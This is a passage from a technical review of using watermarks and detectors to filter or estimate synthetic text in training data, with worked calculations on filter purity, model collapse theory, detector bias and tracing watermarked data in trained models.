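The detector's task was also easy, because it was distinguishing Wikipedia articles from the output of small models, and the unfiltered models' text became easier to recognize as it got worse. The detector's accuracy dropped from 95 to 86 percent on unfamiliar subjects and text from GPT-4. Current chatbots write far better than GPT-2, and people have edited much of the synthetic text on the web.

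Weighting pages instead of deleting them would make less difference with a watermark, because a watermark usually gives a clear result or none. In the earlier example of 1,000 web pages, about 7 percent of the flagged pages are human, compared with 85 percent of the rest. Using those percentages as weights produces a training set that is 84 percent human, while deleting the flagged pages produces one that is 85 percent human. Most of the remaining errors are unmarked synthetic pages, which the weights cannot separate from the human ones. A curator could remove pages with a strong watermark and use a trained detector to weight the others.

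### Scoring a whole collection at once

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a whole collection, or a block of documents within it, instead of making billions of uncertain decisions about single documents. Errors on single documents then tend to average out. The score combines measurements of how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases tail off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Synthetic text should show less variety, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement. The score is the distance between the block's measurements and those of text from before generative models became common.

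A curator could then remove the most suspicious blocks until the rest looked normal. The method needs no watermark or help from providers, and it could suit collections in which whole websites are synthetic. If a block mixes human and synthetic pages, removing it discards both.

The evidence so far is very thin. Myakala and colleagues built test collections of 20 documents from a handful of human sentences and repetitive templates. The score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of synthetic text (1 would be perfect), but vocabulary alone did better, at 0.97. The templates were crude, and text from a good chatbot would be harder to detect.

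When the threshold was set using only the 15 clean documents that had defined "normal", the method wrongly flagged 21 percent of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents, although the target was 5 percent. Setting it with 100 other clean documents brought the rate to between 4 and 7 percent for every type of text. Most of these documents came from templates, so rates on real contracts or medical notes could differ.

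Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing suspicious blocks helped a model learn. They hid eight invented facts in a collection that was 70 percent synthetic and fine-tuned a small model on it. Without filtering, the model learned all eight facts, or seven with a different source of synthetic text, so filtering had no damage to repair. Removing up to 60 percent of the blocks made no difference. At 75 percent, the filter had already removed most of the synthetic blocks and began deleting the facts, and the model's score fell to six out of eight with one source and five with the other. A curator who overestimates the synthetic share therefore risks setting the filter too high and deleting human knowledge.

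The score also takes a lot of computation. On ordinary processors and without optimization, it took 3,700 to 7,000 processor-hours per billion tokens, while TextSeal's plain watermark test would need about two. Graphics processors would narrow that gap, and a less demanding first pass cut the computation by about 62 percent, but checking for a watermark, where one exists, will very likely still take much less.

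### No full test with a watermark

No published experiment appears to have run the whole cycle with an actual watermark as the filter. Such an experiment would have a model write watermarked text, mix it with human text, remove whatever the watermark detector flags, train the next model on the remainder, and repeat. Neither Google's 2011 translation team nor Kerner and colleagues, who designed BitMark, ran one. *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation* (2026) treats the subject as a statistical problem.

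The case for using watermarks to protect against model collapse rests on two claims, that detectors can find marked content and that models trained on a higher share of human data usually do better. Both have reasonable support, but the experiments supporting the second relied on perfect knowledge of which texts were synthetic or on a trained detector, rather than on watermarks.

A watermark filter would be far from perfect at telling synthetic text from human text. With the coverage and error rates from the example of 1,000 web pages, it would raise the human share of a half-human pool from 50 to 64 percent. Drayson and colleagues used a half-human pool in some of their runs. Since even their weighting method usually improved perplexity by less than 8 percent, the filter's benefit could be too small to notice in models of this size.

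Synthetic text that gets past a watermark filter leans towards code, reference material and short or heavily edited pages. An experiment that imitated the filter by deleting synthetic texts at random would miss this bias. Nobody knows whether the remaining text would do more or less harm than average synthetic text.

The missing experiment should not be hard to run, because Drayson and colleagues used small models and a public dataset. Another group could repeat their work with a green-list watermark in place of the trained detector. The group would need to compare the watermark filter with no filter, a perfect filter and random deletion of the same number of texts, and give every model the same amount of training. They should also have someone edit part of the marked text before filtering, and test the final models on rare words and facts as well as perplexity.

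## How reliable the separation must be

The purity of a filtered training set depends on the real share α, the false positive rate f and the miss rate m. The filter keeps a fraction 1 − f of the human items and a fraction m of the synthetic ones, so

purity = α(1 − f) / [α(1 − f) + (1 − α)m]

If only 100 of every 1,000 new text items on the web are human-made (α = 0.1), a filter with f = 1 percent and m = 5 percent keeps 99 human items and 45 synthetic ones, for a purity of 69 percent.

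A miss rate that low requires every provider to mark its output. If providers mark only 60 percent of synthetic items and the detector finds 95 percent of the marks, it catches 0.6 × 0.95 = 57 percent of synthetic items and misses 43 percent. The filter then keeps 387 synthetic items alongside the 99 human ones, so purity is 20 percent.

| Coverage | Marks the detector finds | Miss rate | Purity |
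|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 43% | 20% |
| 60% | 100% | 40% | 22% |
| 90% | 95% | 14.5% | 43% |
| 100% | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| 100% | 95% | 5% | 69% |

At 60 percent coverage, a perfect detector adds only two points. If every provider takes part, a detector that finds only 70 percent of the marks does better than a perfect detector at 60 percent coverage.

Filtering multiplies the ratio of human to synthetic items by (1 − f)/m, where f is the fraction of human items wrongly removed and m is the miss rate, the fraction of synthetic items that get through. The ratio here starts at 1 to 9, so a curator who wants at least as much human as synthetic material needs a factor of 9, and therefore a miss rate of at most 11 percent. A watermark detector can achieve that only if providers mark at least 89 percent of synthetic content, and actual coverage is far lower. Making the filtered set 90 percent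 human would require a miss rate of about 1.2 percent.

False positives hardly affect purity. Raising the false positive rate f from 1 to 10 percent lowers purity from 69 to 67 percent. But at 10 percent the curator also loses a tenth of the human data, and purity doesn't measure that loss.

### What a mixed batch is worth

The effective sample size of mixed data is the number of purely human samples that would give the same estimation error, so it accounts for both purity and quantity. *Model non-collapse* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2025) studies it for a model that learns only how often each symbol in a fixed list occurs. The first model learns from human samples. In every later batch, a fraction α of the samples is human and the rest is output from the previous model. The samples aren't labeled as human or synthetic, but the developer knows α and the previous model's frequencies.

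Suppose people use "heron" with frequency p, and the previous model uses it with frequency q. The new batch should contain it with frequency αp + (1 − α)q, so the developer can subtract the model's contribution:

estimate of p = [observed frequency − (1 − α)q] / α

Dividing by α also magnifies the random error in the observed frequency. With α = 0.1, the error grows tenfold and its variance a hundredfold. A batch of n unlabelled items therefore gives an estimate about as precise as nα² human items would. With perfect labels, the developer could discard the synthetic items and keep nα human ones. For a million items with α = 0.1, perfect labels would leave 100,000 human samples, while the unlabelled batch is equivalent to only about 10,000.

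If α stays constant, the loss from missing labels is a constant factor of about 1/α. Kanabar and Gastpar count this as avoiding collapse, because the error still shrinks at the same rate as more data arrives. A developer running short of human text would still notice a tenfold loss. If α falls towards zero, the loss can grow without limit.

### What a detector adds

In *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation*, the same two researchers give the developer a watermark detector. The detector can return a yes or no, or a graded score. Let Q₁(w) be the chance that a human item produces the signal w, and Q₀(w) the chance that a synthetic item does. The effective sample size becomes nα² × (1 + χ²), where

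1 + χ² = sum over all signals w of Q₁(w)² / [αQ₁(w) + (1 − α)Q₀(w)]

If human and synthetic items produce each signal equally often, the sum is 1 and the detector adds nothing. A perfect detector raises the sum to 1/α, which makes the batch worth nα.

For the filter with full coverage, the "human" signal contributes 0.99² / (0.099 + 0.045) = 6.8 to the gain and the "synthetic" signal adds almost nothing, so the total is 6.8 out of a possible 10. With 60 percent coverage, the same calculation gives a gain of only 2.0.

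Since nearly all the value comes from items that pass the filter, the formula reduces to a rule of thumb:

effective sample size ≈ human items kept × purity

With full coverage, a million items yield the equivalent of 99,000 × 0.69, or about 68,000, human items. In the earlier web example, where 76 percent of pages were human and half the synthetic ones carried a mark, a million unfiltered pages would be worth about 578,000 human ones. The filter raises that to 640,000. Perfect labels would raise it to 760,000, so at today's proportions even a perfect filter would add less than a third.

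### Why misses must shrink as human data gets rarer

Kanabar and Gastpar also prove that the gain can't exceed 1/max(α, ε). Here ε is the smallest ratio, across all signals, of the chance that a synthetic item produces the signal to the chance that a human item does. For a yes-or-no filter that rarely flags human work, ε is roughly the miss rate.

| Real share | Largest possible gain | Gain with 5% misses | Miss rate that preserves half the value of perfect labels |
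|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6.8 | 11% |
| 1% | 100 | 16.5 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19 | 0.1% |

If 0.1 percent of a million items are human, the set contains 1,000 human items, and a filter that misses 5 percent of synthetic items lets through about 50,000 of them. So a filter with a constant miss rate can become nearly useless as human data becomes scarcer. For the filter to stay useful, its miss rate has to fall roughly in proportion to the human share. That would be very hard with watermarks, because the miss rate can never be lower than the share of synthetic content that has no readable watermark.

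The theorem guarantees that a developer can achieve the stated effective sample size under two conditions. First, each batch must be large enough for every detector signal to appear reliably. In the example with full coverage, about 150 items are enough. Second, the batch must not contain more human items than the total effective sample size so far, counting the new batch at its unlabelled value. A first batch of a million items with α = 0.1 therefore requires at least 90,000 human samples to start with.

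The companion theorem gives a lower bound on the error of any method. It applies once the total effective sample size reaches a quarter of the number of symbols, and it includes an extra term that matters when human data disappears very quickly. The guaranteed error and this lower bound differ by a constant factor of up to about 1,500, so the theorems are much better evidence for how error scales than for its size.

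Kanabar and Gastpar propose *masking* to narrow the remaining gap in theory. In some randomly chosen rounds, the developer releases a model that outputs only one symbol, so any other symbol in the next batch must come from a human. This is impractical because nobody would use such a model, and it fails if other models' output reaches the batch.

The bigger problem for a curator is that the theorems assume the developer knows α, knows exactly which model produced the synthetic items, and subtracts that model's contribution during training. A web crawl contains text from many models, and developers do not normally train a language model by subtracting another one's output. Bakshi and Chakraborty, whose film-plot experiment is described in the previous section, suggest a correction of this kind as future work, once someone can estimate the mixture reliably.

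### Confirming human work instead

A detector can also decline to answer. Suppose it gives no verdict on a fraction ε of all items, human or synthetic, and is always right about the rest. (Here ε is the probability of no verdict.) The signal "human" then comes only from human items, and "no verdict" is equally common for both kinds, so

1 + χ² = (1 − ε)² / [α(1 − ε)] + ε² / ε = (1 − ε)/α + ε

With α = 0.1, a detector that makes no errors but gives no verdict on 43 percent of items has a gain of 6.1. The watermark filter that mistakes 43 percent of synthetic items for human ones has a gain of only 2.0. The error-free detector does better because it positively identifies many human items, whereas a missing watermark is only weak evidence that a person made something.

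A curator with no watermark detector might instead be able to certify some human items with complete confidence, perhaps through signed camera records or publishers who vouch for their articles. By the same formula, certifying one human item in eight would help as much as the watermark filter with 60 percent coverage. But the certified items would have to be typical of human work in general, and newspaper articles don't represent forum posts or recipes well.

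### When filtering makes the next model worse

Bakshi and Chakraborty use a similar model of word frequencies but reach an apparently opposite result. In their main analysis, each new model trains only on the newest batch, and the developer makes no correction for synthetic items. If R₀ is the first model's expected squared error and n₀ the size of its human dataset, the error of model t is

R_t = (n₀/n_t)R₀ + [(n_t − 1)/n_t](1 − α_t)²R_{t−1}

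The first term is the random error from the new batch of n_t items. The second is the error inherited from the previous model, which shrinks as the share of new human data rises. If all batches are the same large size and α is constant, the error settles at R₀ / [1 − (1 − α)²]. With α = 0.1, this is 5.3 times the first model's error.

Filtering raises the human share to the purity of the filtered data, but it also shrinks the batch. Putting both changes into the recurrence gives

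long-run error / R₀ = 1 / [α(1 − f)(2 − purity)]

In this setting, better filters produce worse models. The result is 5.6 for the filter with 60 percent coverage, 7.7 for the one with full coverage, and 10 for a perfect filter. These figures come from applying Bakshi and Chakraborty's formulas to the example and don't appear in their paper.

Filtering out synthetic text also removes some of what earlier models learned from human data. If the first model had a million human items and a perfect filter leaves each later model with 100,000, each later model's error is ten times as large as the first's. Without the filter, a model also learns indirectly from human items in earlier batches, because the previous model's output reflects them. The developer can't recover that information from the original data, having already thrown it away.

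A developer who keeps past human data avoids this loss. With a perfect filter, ten new batches add a million human items to the original million, which cuts the error to half of R₀. A developer who keeps only the newest batch might preserve some earlier learning by continuing to train the old model, but the recurrence does not cover that case.

### Keeping everything without labels

A developer is likely to keep old data without knowing which items humans made. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this case for numerical data that follows a bell curve in several dimensions. Each round adds a mixture of new human data and the current model's output to the collection, and the next model is fitted to all of it.

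The table compares Turgeman and Tirer's setting with Bakshi and Chakraborty's when α = 0.1. Errors are multiples of the first model's squared error, for large batches of equal size before filtering. The factor of 32 is Turgeman and Tirer's, and the other figures are calculated from the two papers' formulas.

| Filter | Long-run error, newest batch only | Error after ten new batches, all data kept | Data needed to halve the error later on, all data kept |
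|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.11 | 32 times as much |
| 60% coverage | 5.6 | 0.96 | 5.5 times |
| Full coverage | 7.7 | 0.60 | 2 times |
| Perfect | 10 | 0.50 | 2 times |

When developers keep the data that passes the filter, the ranking of filters reverses. The last column reflects a sharp change that Turgeman and Tirer prove at a human share of one half. If N is the total amount of data, the squared error of the estimated average falls in proportion to

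- 1/N, if more than half of each new batch is human
- (ln N)/N, if exactly half is
- 1/N^(2α), if less than half is

When α, the share of human data, is above one half, synthetic data makes the error larger by a constant factor, but the error still falls as fast as it would with human data alone. The error falls more slowly when α is below one half, and at α = 0.01 the developer would need about 10^15 times as much data to halve it. Purity takes the place of α for a filtered collection, so there is good reason to aim for a purity above 50 percent, which in the example means a miss rate below 11 percent.

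Today's web appears to be above that line even without a filter. If the synthetic share of pages kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach half in late 2029. The share among newly written pages could reach half earlier, and it matters more because the theorem concerns the share in each new batch.

The paper's title refers to a result about α, the human share of each new batch, falling towards zero. The error eventually vanishes if and only if the sum over all rounds of α times the batch's fraction of the whole collection is infinite. With equal batches, α in round t can fall like 1/ln t, but 1/√t is too fast. At round 1,000, those shares would be about 14 percent and 3 percent. Failing this condition mostly means a lack of progress rather than a catastrophe, because even with no new human data, the squared error of the average never exceeds twice its initial value.

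"Avoidable" therefore applies only to the very long run. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulations with α = 0.1, the error rose by 25 percent before it began to fall. After about a million samples, 100,000 of them human, the unlabelled collection was only about as informative as 100 human samples. Under Kanabar and Gastpar's formula, a comparable mixture is as informative as about 10,000 human samples. Their figure is higher because their developer subtracts the previous model's contribution, while Turgeman and Tirer's pools all the data, which is closer to ordinary training.

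Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Whenever new photographs made up a fixed share of each batch, the generator stayed better than the first one. When 75 percent of each batch was human data, quality improved at about the same pace as with human data alone, but from a slightly worse level. They estimate that discarding the generated images would help far more when only 25 percent was human data. But with a low share of human data, the generator eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

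### Models that write rare words too seldom

A possible explanation is that real models do not reproduce their training data faithfully. In Turgeman and Tirer's theory, the model's output is a fair sample of what it has learned, so errors are random and gradually average out. Many chatbots favour likely words, which causes errors that are always in the same direction and so do not average out.

Suppose each model writes a rare word half as often as the word appears in its training data. If a fraction A of every batch is human, the word's frequency in the training data settles at 2A/(1 + A) of its true frequency, the point where human writing replaces the word as fast as the models lose it. With no filter and a tenth of the data human, it settles at 18 percent. The filter with 60 percent coverage raises this to 34 percent, and the one with full coverage raises it to 81 percent. Collecting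 more data of the same purity would not help. This toy example suggests that high purity matters more than the bell-curve theorem implies.

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, analyse a more general version that includes both a tilt towards likely or unlikely outcomes and a persistent training error. They ask how much human data per synthetic item guarantees that the model stays close to a stable mixture. Earlier work measured closeness by straight-line distance, which is misleading when the vocabulary is large. Two models that share no words can look almost identical by that measure if each spreads its probability over enough words. With a distance designed for probabilities, the required human share is much higher.

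Their guarantee is too demanding to serve as a target. The required ratio of human to synthetic items grows roughly with the inverse square of the rarest outcome's probability. If the rarest word appears once in a million words, the guarantee requires more than a trillion human items for every synthetic one. Meeting this ratio is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary. The guarantee is still useful to curators as a warning that rare words need a purer dataset than common ones do.

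### Choosing a threshold

A detector's threshold trades false positives against misses, and the best setting depends on what happens to flagged items. When a school uses a detector, each false positive can become an accusation against a student, so Turnitin aims for a false positive rate below 1 percent, according to its *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*. Turnitin also said it would rather miss some questionable material than accuse someone falsely, according to the University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors*. Even so, US universities are turning away from such tools, Chopra reports in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026).

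A curator who wrongly discards a page does little harm, and other pages often contain the same information. The table compares a strict threshold (1 percent false positives, 5 percent misses) with a lenient one (10 percent false positives, 1 percent misses). The curator's rows give effective sample size, calculated with Kanabar and Gastpar's formula, as a percentage of what perfect labels would provide.

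| Situation | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| School: honest students flagged, out of 900 | 9 | 90 |
| Curator: 10% of data human, every synthetic item marked | 68% | 82% |
| Curator: 76% human, every synthetic item marked | 97% | 92% |
| Curator: 10% human, 60% of synthetic items marked | 20% | 18% |

If chatbots wrote another 100 essays at the school, the lenient threshold would flag 99 of them along with the 90 honest ones, so almost half of the accusations would be false. The same threshold is better for a curator with little human data and full coverage, because removing 36 more synthetic items from every 1,000 is worth losing nine human ones.

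The lenient threshold stops being worthwhile when human data is plentiful, because there is less synthetic material to remove and more human material to lose. It also does worse when many synthetic items are unmarked, because they have no watermark to detect at any threshold. In the last row, lowering the threshold reduces misses only from 43 to about 41 percent of synthetic items. A curator can tolerate more false positives than a school can, but the present mix of mostly human pages and low watermark coverage still favours a strict threshold for watermarks.

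### Errors that fall on particular kinds of writing

All these calculations assume that a filter is equally likely to misjudge any human page. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of human pages, but all of them belong to one kind of writing that makes up 2 percent of human pages. The filter then removes half of that writing, although its overall false positive rate still looks excellent. A larger crawl would not correct the imbalance, because the filter would discard the same proportion of that writing.

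*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarizes several studies in which trained detectors wrongly flagged English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written more often than those by native speakers. The survey also describes an audit of four detectors on 1,992 excerpts from everyday genres, in which open detectors mistook up to 78 percent of human text for machine text. *Style as a Confound* (2026) attributes the bias against non-native writers to their smaller vocabulary, simpler sentences and more frequent repetition, which are also common in machine-written text.

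*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that non-native writers of Czech produced less predictable text than native writers, the opposite of the pattern in the English essays. A detector that treats predictable text as suspicious could therefore be biased in favour of the non-native writers. A curator has to measure error rates separately for each language and type of writing. Crawls from before 2022 are a convenient source of human text for this.

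A watermark's false alarms depend much less on style, but they can still differ by language. *ByteMark* (2026) reports tests in which a threshold expected to flag 2.3 percent of human text flagged 5.1 percent of Chinese text and 4.0 percent of German text when the detector counted repeated passages more than once. The usual remedy is to count each repeated passage only once, which *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) justifies theoretically.

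The miss rate also varies by language. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) finds that, for watermarks made of look-alike letters and invisible characters, the length of text needed for detection differs by a factor of 2.7 between languages. A filter that relies on such a watermark would miss short synthetic texts more often in some languages, leaving the human data in those languages less pure.

Biased selection can do more damage when it happens in every generation. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers an organisation, such as a hospital, that judges synthetic data by how closely it resembles the organisation's own limited records. In the paper's model, each generation produces new data, a filter keeps the items closest to a fixed reference point, and the next model trains on everything kept so far. Qiao, Du and colleagues prove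 that variety shrinks towards zero, although keeping all past data without selection would prevent this.

That model includes no new human data after the start, so it overestimates the danger for a web crawl. It also concerns filters that choose among synthetic items, whereas a watermark filter is meant to remove them. But a trained detector or quality classifier that favors typical-looking pages has a similar effect on the synthetic text it lets through. If each new model helps define what counts as typical, the bias could build up.

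This kind of loss is easy to overlook. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained an image generator on a mix of real clothing pictures and slightly distorted output from the previous generator. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. The distortion had pushed pictures of other items into the bag category while blurring the real bags. A curator who checks a filter only by counting the pages left in each language or subject could miss a similar loss, and should also check whether rare words and facts survive within each group.

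## Estimating the synthetic share, and tracing it in a trained model

A filter has to classify every page. Even a watermark too weak for that can help estimate how much of a crawl is synthetic, or determine whether a finished model was trained on marked text.

### From a flag rate to a share

Let s be the share of pages that a provider's model generated with a watermark, d the fraction of those pages that the detector still finds, and f the false positive rate. The detector flags a fraction d of the marked pages and a fraction f of all the others, so

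flag rate = sd + (1 − s)f

Solving for s gives

s = (flag rate − f) / (d − f)

If the detector flags 30 percent of pages, with a false positive rate f of 1 percent and a detection rate d of 80 percent, the marked share is (0.30 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 37 percent. Epidemiologists have long used this correction for screening tests. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (Ye, 2026) cites a version from 1978.

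The marked share is a lower bound on the synthetic share, because synthetic pages without a readable mark trigger the detector no more often than human pages do. In the earlier example of 1,000 web pages, 240 were synthetic and 120 carried a mark, so a perfect estimate of the marked share would be 12 percent, although the true synthetic share is 24 percent. Dividing the marked share by coverage, the fraction of synthetic pages with a readable mark, would correct this, but a curator seldom knows the coverage. It may be more useful to estimate coverage from the two shares. If a trained detector gives a synthetic share of 24 percent and a watermark detector gives a marked share of 12 percent, coverage is about half, and a watermark filter cannot catch more than about half of the synthetic pages.

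The estimate needs only a random sample of pages. With a sample of 2,000 and the figures above, its standard error is 1.3 percentage points. A provider that refuses to scan billions of pages might agree to scan 2,000. Even a detector that found only 20 percent of marked pages would estimate the same share with a standard error of about 3 points, although it would be a very poor filter.

Errors in the detection rate d and the false positive rate f distort the estimate more than a small sample does. If editing has cut d to 50 percent, a 30 percent flag rate means 59 percent of pages are marked, not 37 percent. An error in f matters most when marked pages are rare. If the detector flags 2 percent of pages, the estimated share is 1.3 percent with f = 1 percent but 0.6 percent with f = 1.5 percent.

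### When nobody knows how much people edited

Ye deals with an unknown detection rate by calculating a range for the marked share. In the example, if the detector found every marked page, a 30 percent flag rate would mean a marked share of 29 percent. If it found at least half of them, the share could be no higher than 59 percent. Without a minimum detection rate, the upper limit is 100 percent, because a heavily edited marked page can look exactly like a human one.

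The minimum depends on how much of the signal survives editing, how many words people replace in place, and how predictable the model's text was. A curator cannot work these out from the collection itself, so Ye recommends reporting the upper limit under several sets of assumptions.

Replacing words weakens the watermark signal more than most calculations assume. With Gumbel-max, the model's original word won the keyed draw, so any replacement is a word that lost it. The replacement therefore tends to have a lower keyed number than a random word would, and adds less to the score than a word of ordinary human text.

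Ye tested the method on text from two small open models, with Gumbel-max and green-list watermarks. Each test collection held 2,000 documents, of which 20 percent were marked and then randomly edited. With the assumption that at least 30 percent of the signal survived, the estimated range for the marked share typically ran from 14 to 38 percent. The range always contained the true share, but it is too wide to be of much use to a curator. Longer documents and larger collections narrow it considerably. In simulations with 20,000 documents of 500 tokens each, a typical range was 19.1 to 21.8 percent.

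When another model paraphrased the green-list documents, the lower limit fell to between 2 and 4 percent. Paraphrasing also weakened the mark more than the method assumes. The range still contained the true share, but Ye warns that it may have been wide enough to hide this problem.

Small errors in the false positive rate matter more in large collections. Ye simulated human documents whose false positive rate was off by up to one percentage point, about the largest deviation among 12,000 real human documents. With 2,000 documents, this did almost no harm. With 100,000 documents, 5 percent of them marked, the range never contained the true share. Random error shrinks as a collection grows but calibration error does not, which is a problem for web crawls because they have billions of pages.

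The remedy is to measure the false positive rate directly by scoring a separate sample of human documents with the same key. This worked in every simulation but widened the estimated range. For 100,000 documents with 5 percent marked, the average range grew from 3.4–6.1 percent to 2.2–7.4 percent with 40,000 reference documents, and to 0.4–9.5 percent with 4,000. Pages from before 2022 could serve as the reference sample if they resemble newer human pages.

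### A watermark made for counting

Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, designed a watermark that can measure a share but cannot reliably identify any single text. They argue that people who feel watched paraphrase their text to escape detection, so a mark that reveals less about each person might survive more often. It works like this:

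1. The model writes a complete answer, and a keyed hash labels the whole text green or red with equal probability.
2. If the text is green, the software releases it.
3. If the text is red, the software releases it with probability e^(−ε). Otherwise the model writes another answer and the process repeats, up to a fixed number of tries.

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, the software releases 37 percent of the red answers the model writes, and about 73 percent of marked texts are green. Half of all other texts are green by chance. With d = 73 percent and f = 50 percent, the share formula gives a marked share of about 20 percent for a collection that is 54.6 percent green. The model has to write about 1.5 answers for each one the software releases.

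In tests on 2,000 continuations of web text, the average error was less than half a percentage point, and about 90 percent of the estimates fell within roughly 7 points of their average. The method did worse on sets of 100 programs that all solved the same problem. If a model almost always writes the same program and that program is labeled red, asking for another answer rarely produces a green one.

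This watermark would be useless for filtering, because a curator who deleted every green page would also delete half of the human-written ones. Changing a single hashed word also gives the text a new random label, as in the whole-sentence version of Google's 2011 watermark. Because people edit what they post on the web, the watermark would probably underestimate the marked share there by a wide margin.

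### Measuring whole media environments

Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks are better suited to this kind of measurement than to judging individual items. They compare it to testing wastewater, which shows how far a disease has spread in a town without testing each resident. A signal too weak to prove anything about one essay can be clear across ten thousand, and someone who can remove the watermark from one text would struggle to remove it from a whole platform's. People also have less reason to evade a count that carries no penalty.

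One example is arXiv, the site where scientists post papers before peer review. It stopped accepting computer-science surveys and position papers that had not yet passed review, because AI-written submissions had overwhelmed its moderators. It judged the problem by rough indicators, but watermarks could have helped it estimate the share of AI-written papers in each category. A music service could likewise estimate the share of synthetic songs in each genre and use the results to adjust its recommendations or payments.

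The approach needs a representative sample, which often only the platform can supply, and enough marked content to measure. Susser and colleagues accept that it would miss content from unmarked models and that people could forge marks. They also suggest that watermarks, unlike wastewater tests, are largely calibrated by design, since the same system inserts and detects the signal. That is roughly true of the false positive rate but much less true of the detection rate, which depends on how people change a text after the model writes it.

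Estimating shares for smaller groups of documents helps a curator choose which ones to use, which an overall share does not. For example, by sampling 500 pages from each of the 480 groups in Olmo 3's web data, a curator could estimate each group's marked share to within a few percentage points and use less of the groups with the highest shares. This would also reduce the use of human pages in those groups, so it works best where whole websites or topics are mostly synthetic. An estimate of the human share also helps a curator choose between a strict and a lenient filter threshold.

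### Correcting a model with the estimated share

Once a developer has an estimate of the human share α, it can correct the new model instead of filtering the data. Bakshi and Chakraborty propose the formula

corrected estimate = old model's estimate + (new model's estimate − old model's estimate) / α

If a fraction α of the new data is human, that data shifts the new model only a fraction α of the way from the old model's estimate to the truth. Dividing that shift by α gives the full distance. This is another form of the subtraction in Kanabar and Gastpar's analysis, but here the developer has to estimate α.

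A watermark estimate of α is too high when only some synthetic text is watermarked, because it counts the unmarked synthetic text as human. Suppose people use "heron" once per thousand words and the old model uses it 0.4 times per thousand.

| Uses of "heron" per 1,000 words | 76% human, half of synthetic text marked | 10% human, 60% of synthetic text marked |
|---|---|---|
| In the new data | 0.86 | 0.46 |
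| Corrected with the true human share | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Corrected with unmarked text counted as human | 0.92 | 0.53 |

At today's proportions, even the flawed correction removes almost half of the error, but it barely helps when human data is scarce. Underestimating α has the opposite effect. In the second case, a developer who estimated the human share at 5 percent would get 1.6 uses per thousand.

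Chance variation can also produce impossible results, even with the right α. If "heron" appeared only 0.3 times per thousand in the second case, the corrected frequency would be negative. Bakshi and Chakraborty did not test the formula, which, like Kanabar and Gastpar's method, assumes that all the synthetic text came from the old model.

### How marked text leaves a trace in a model

*Radioactivity* is the detectable trace that watermarked training data leaves in a model. It arises because a watermark favours the same words whenever the same context recurs. In the earlier green-list example, the watermark raised the chance of "late" from 50 to 88 percent after a particular word. If 5 percent of a new model's training text carries that watermark, "late" follows that word about 52 percent of the time in the full data, and the new model learns that rate instead of 50 percent.

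One such shift is too small to notice, but anyone with the key knows which way every shift should go. If each of a model's word choices leaned towards green by this much, about 11,000 would be enough to reach z = 4.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that the effect occurs in practice. They used Llama-2-chat-7B to generate 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and made a marked and an unmarked version. They then fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1-7B, on mixtures containing 0 to 100 percent marked text.

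Running the ordinary detector on the new model's answers did not work well, because the trace was too faint. Their best test has the model read instead of write:

1. The tester feeds the model text that carries the watermark, which recreates the contexts where the model may have picked up the bias.
2. At each position, the tester records which token the model predicts next.
3. The tester uses the key to check whether each prediction is green, then calculates a p-value from the total.

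The tester must count each combination of context and prediction only once, and must skip any context that appeared earlier in the same passage, since the model could copy the green token that followed it there. In a version of the test that scores the model's written answers, leaving out the second rule gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never seen marked text.

The result depends on the marked share, on access to the model, and on whether the tester has the marked texts that the developer may have used:

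| Access to the model | Tester has the marked training texts | Tester has only other marked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to its predictions | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Written answers only | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 10% marked |

Making the watermark's seed depend on more of the preceding tokens makes the watermark harder to forge but also harder to trace, because longer sequences of tokens recur less often. In a test where all the training text was marked and the tester saw only the model's written answers, the average p-value rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token to 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four.

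More training on the marked text strengthened the trace, while further training on human text weakened it but did not erase it. For a model whose first round of training data was 10 percent marked, a second round on human conversations raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

### Distilled models and image generators

In their 2026 paper on TextSeal, Sander and colleagues tested whether watermarks leave a trace through *distillation*, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers kept about 2,000 to 2,400 solutions for each watermark and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on them. TextSeal, Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text all left a clear trace, with a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal.

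That number comes from close to the easiest conditions possible, since all the training text was marked and the testers had both the model and the exact solutions it was trained on. It is good evidence that a company could show a rival had copied its model's reasoning, but much weaker evidence that anyone could detect the effect of a few marked pages in a web crawl.

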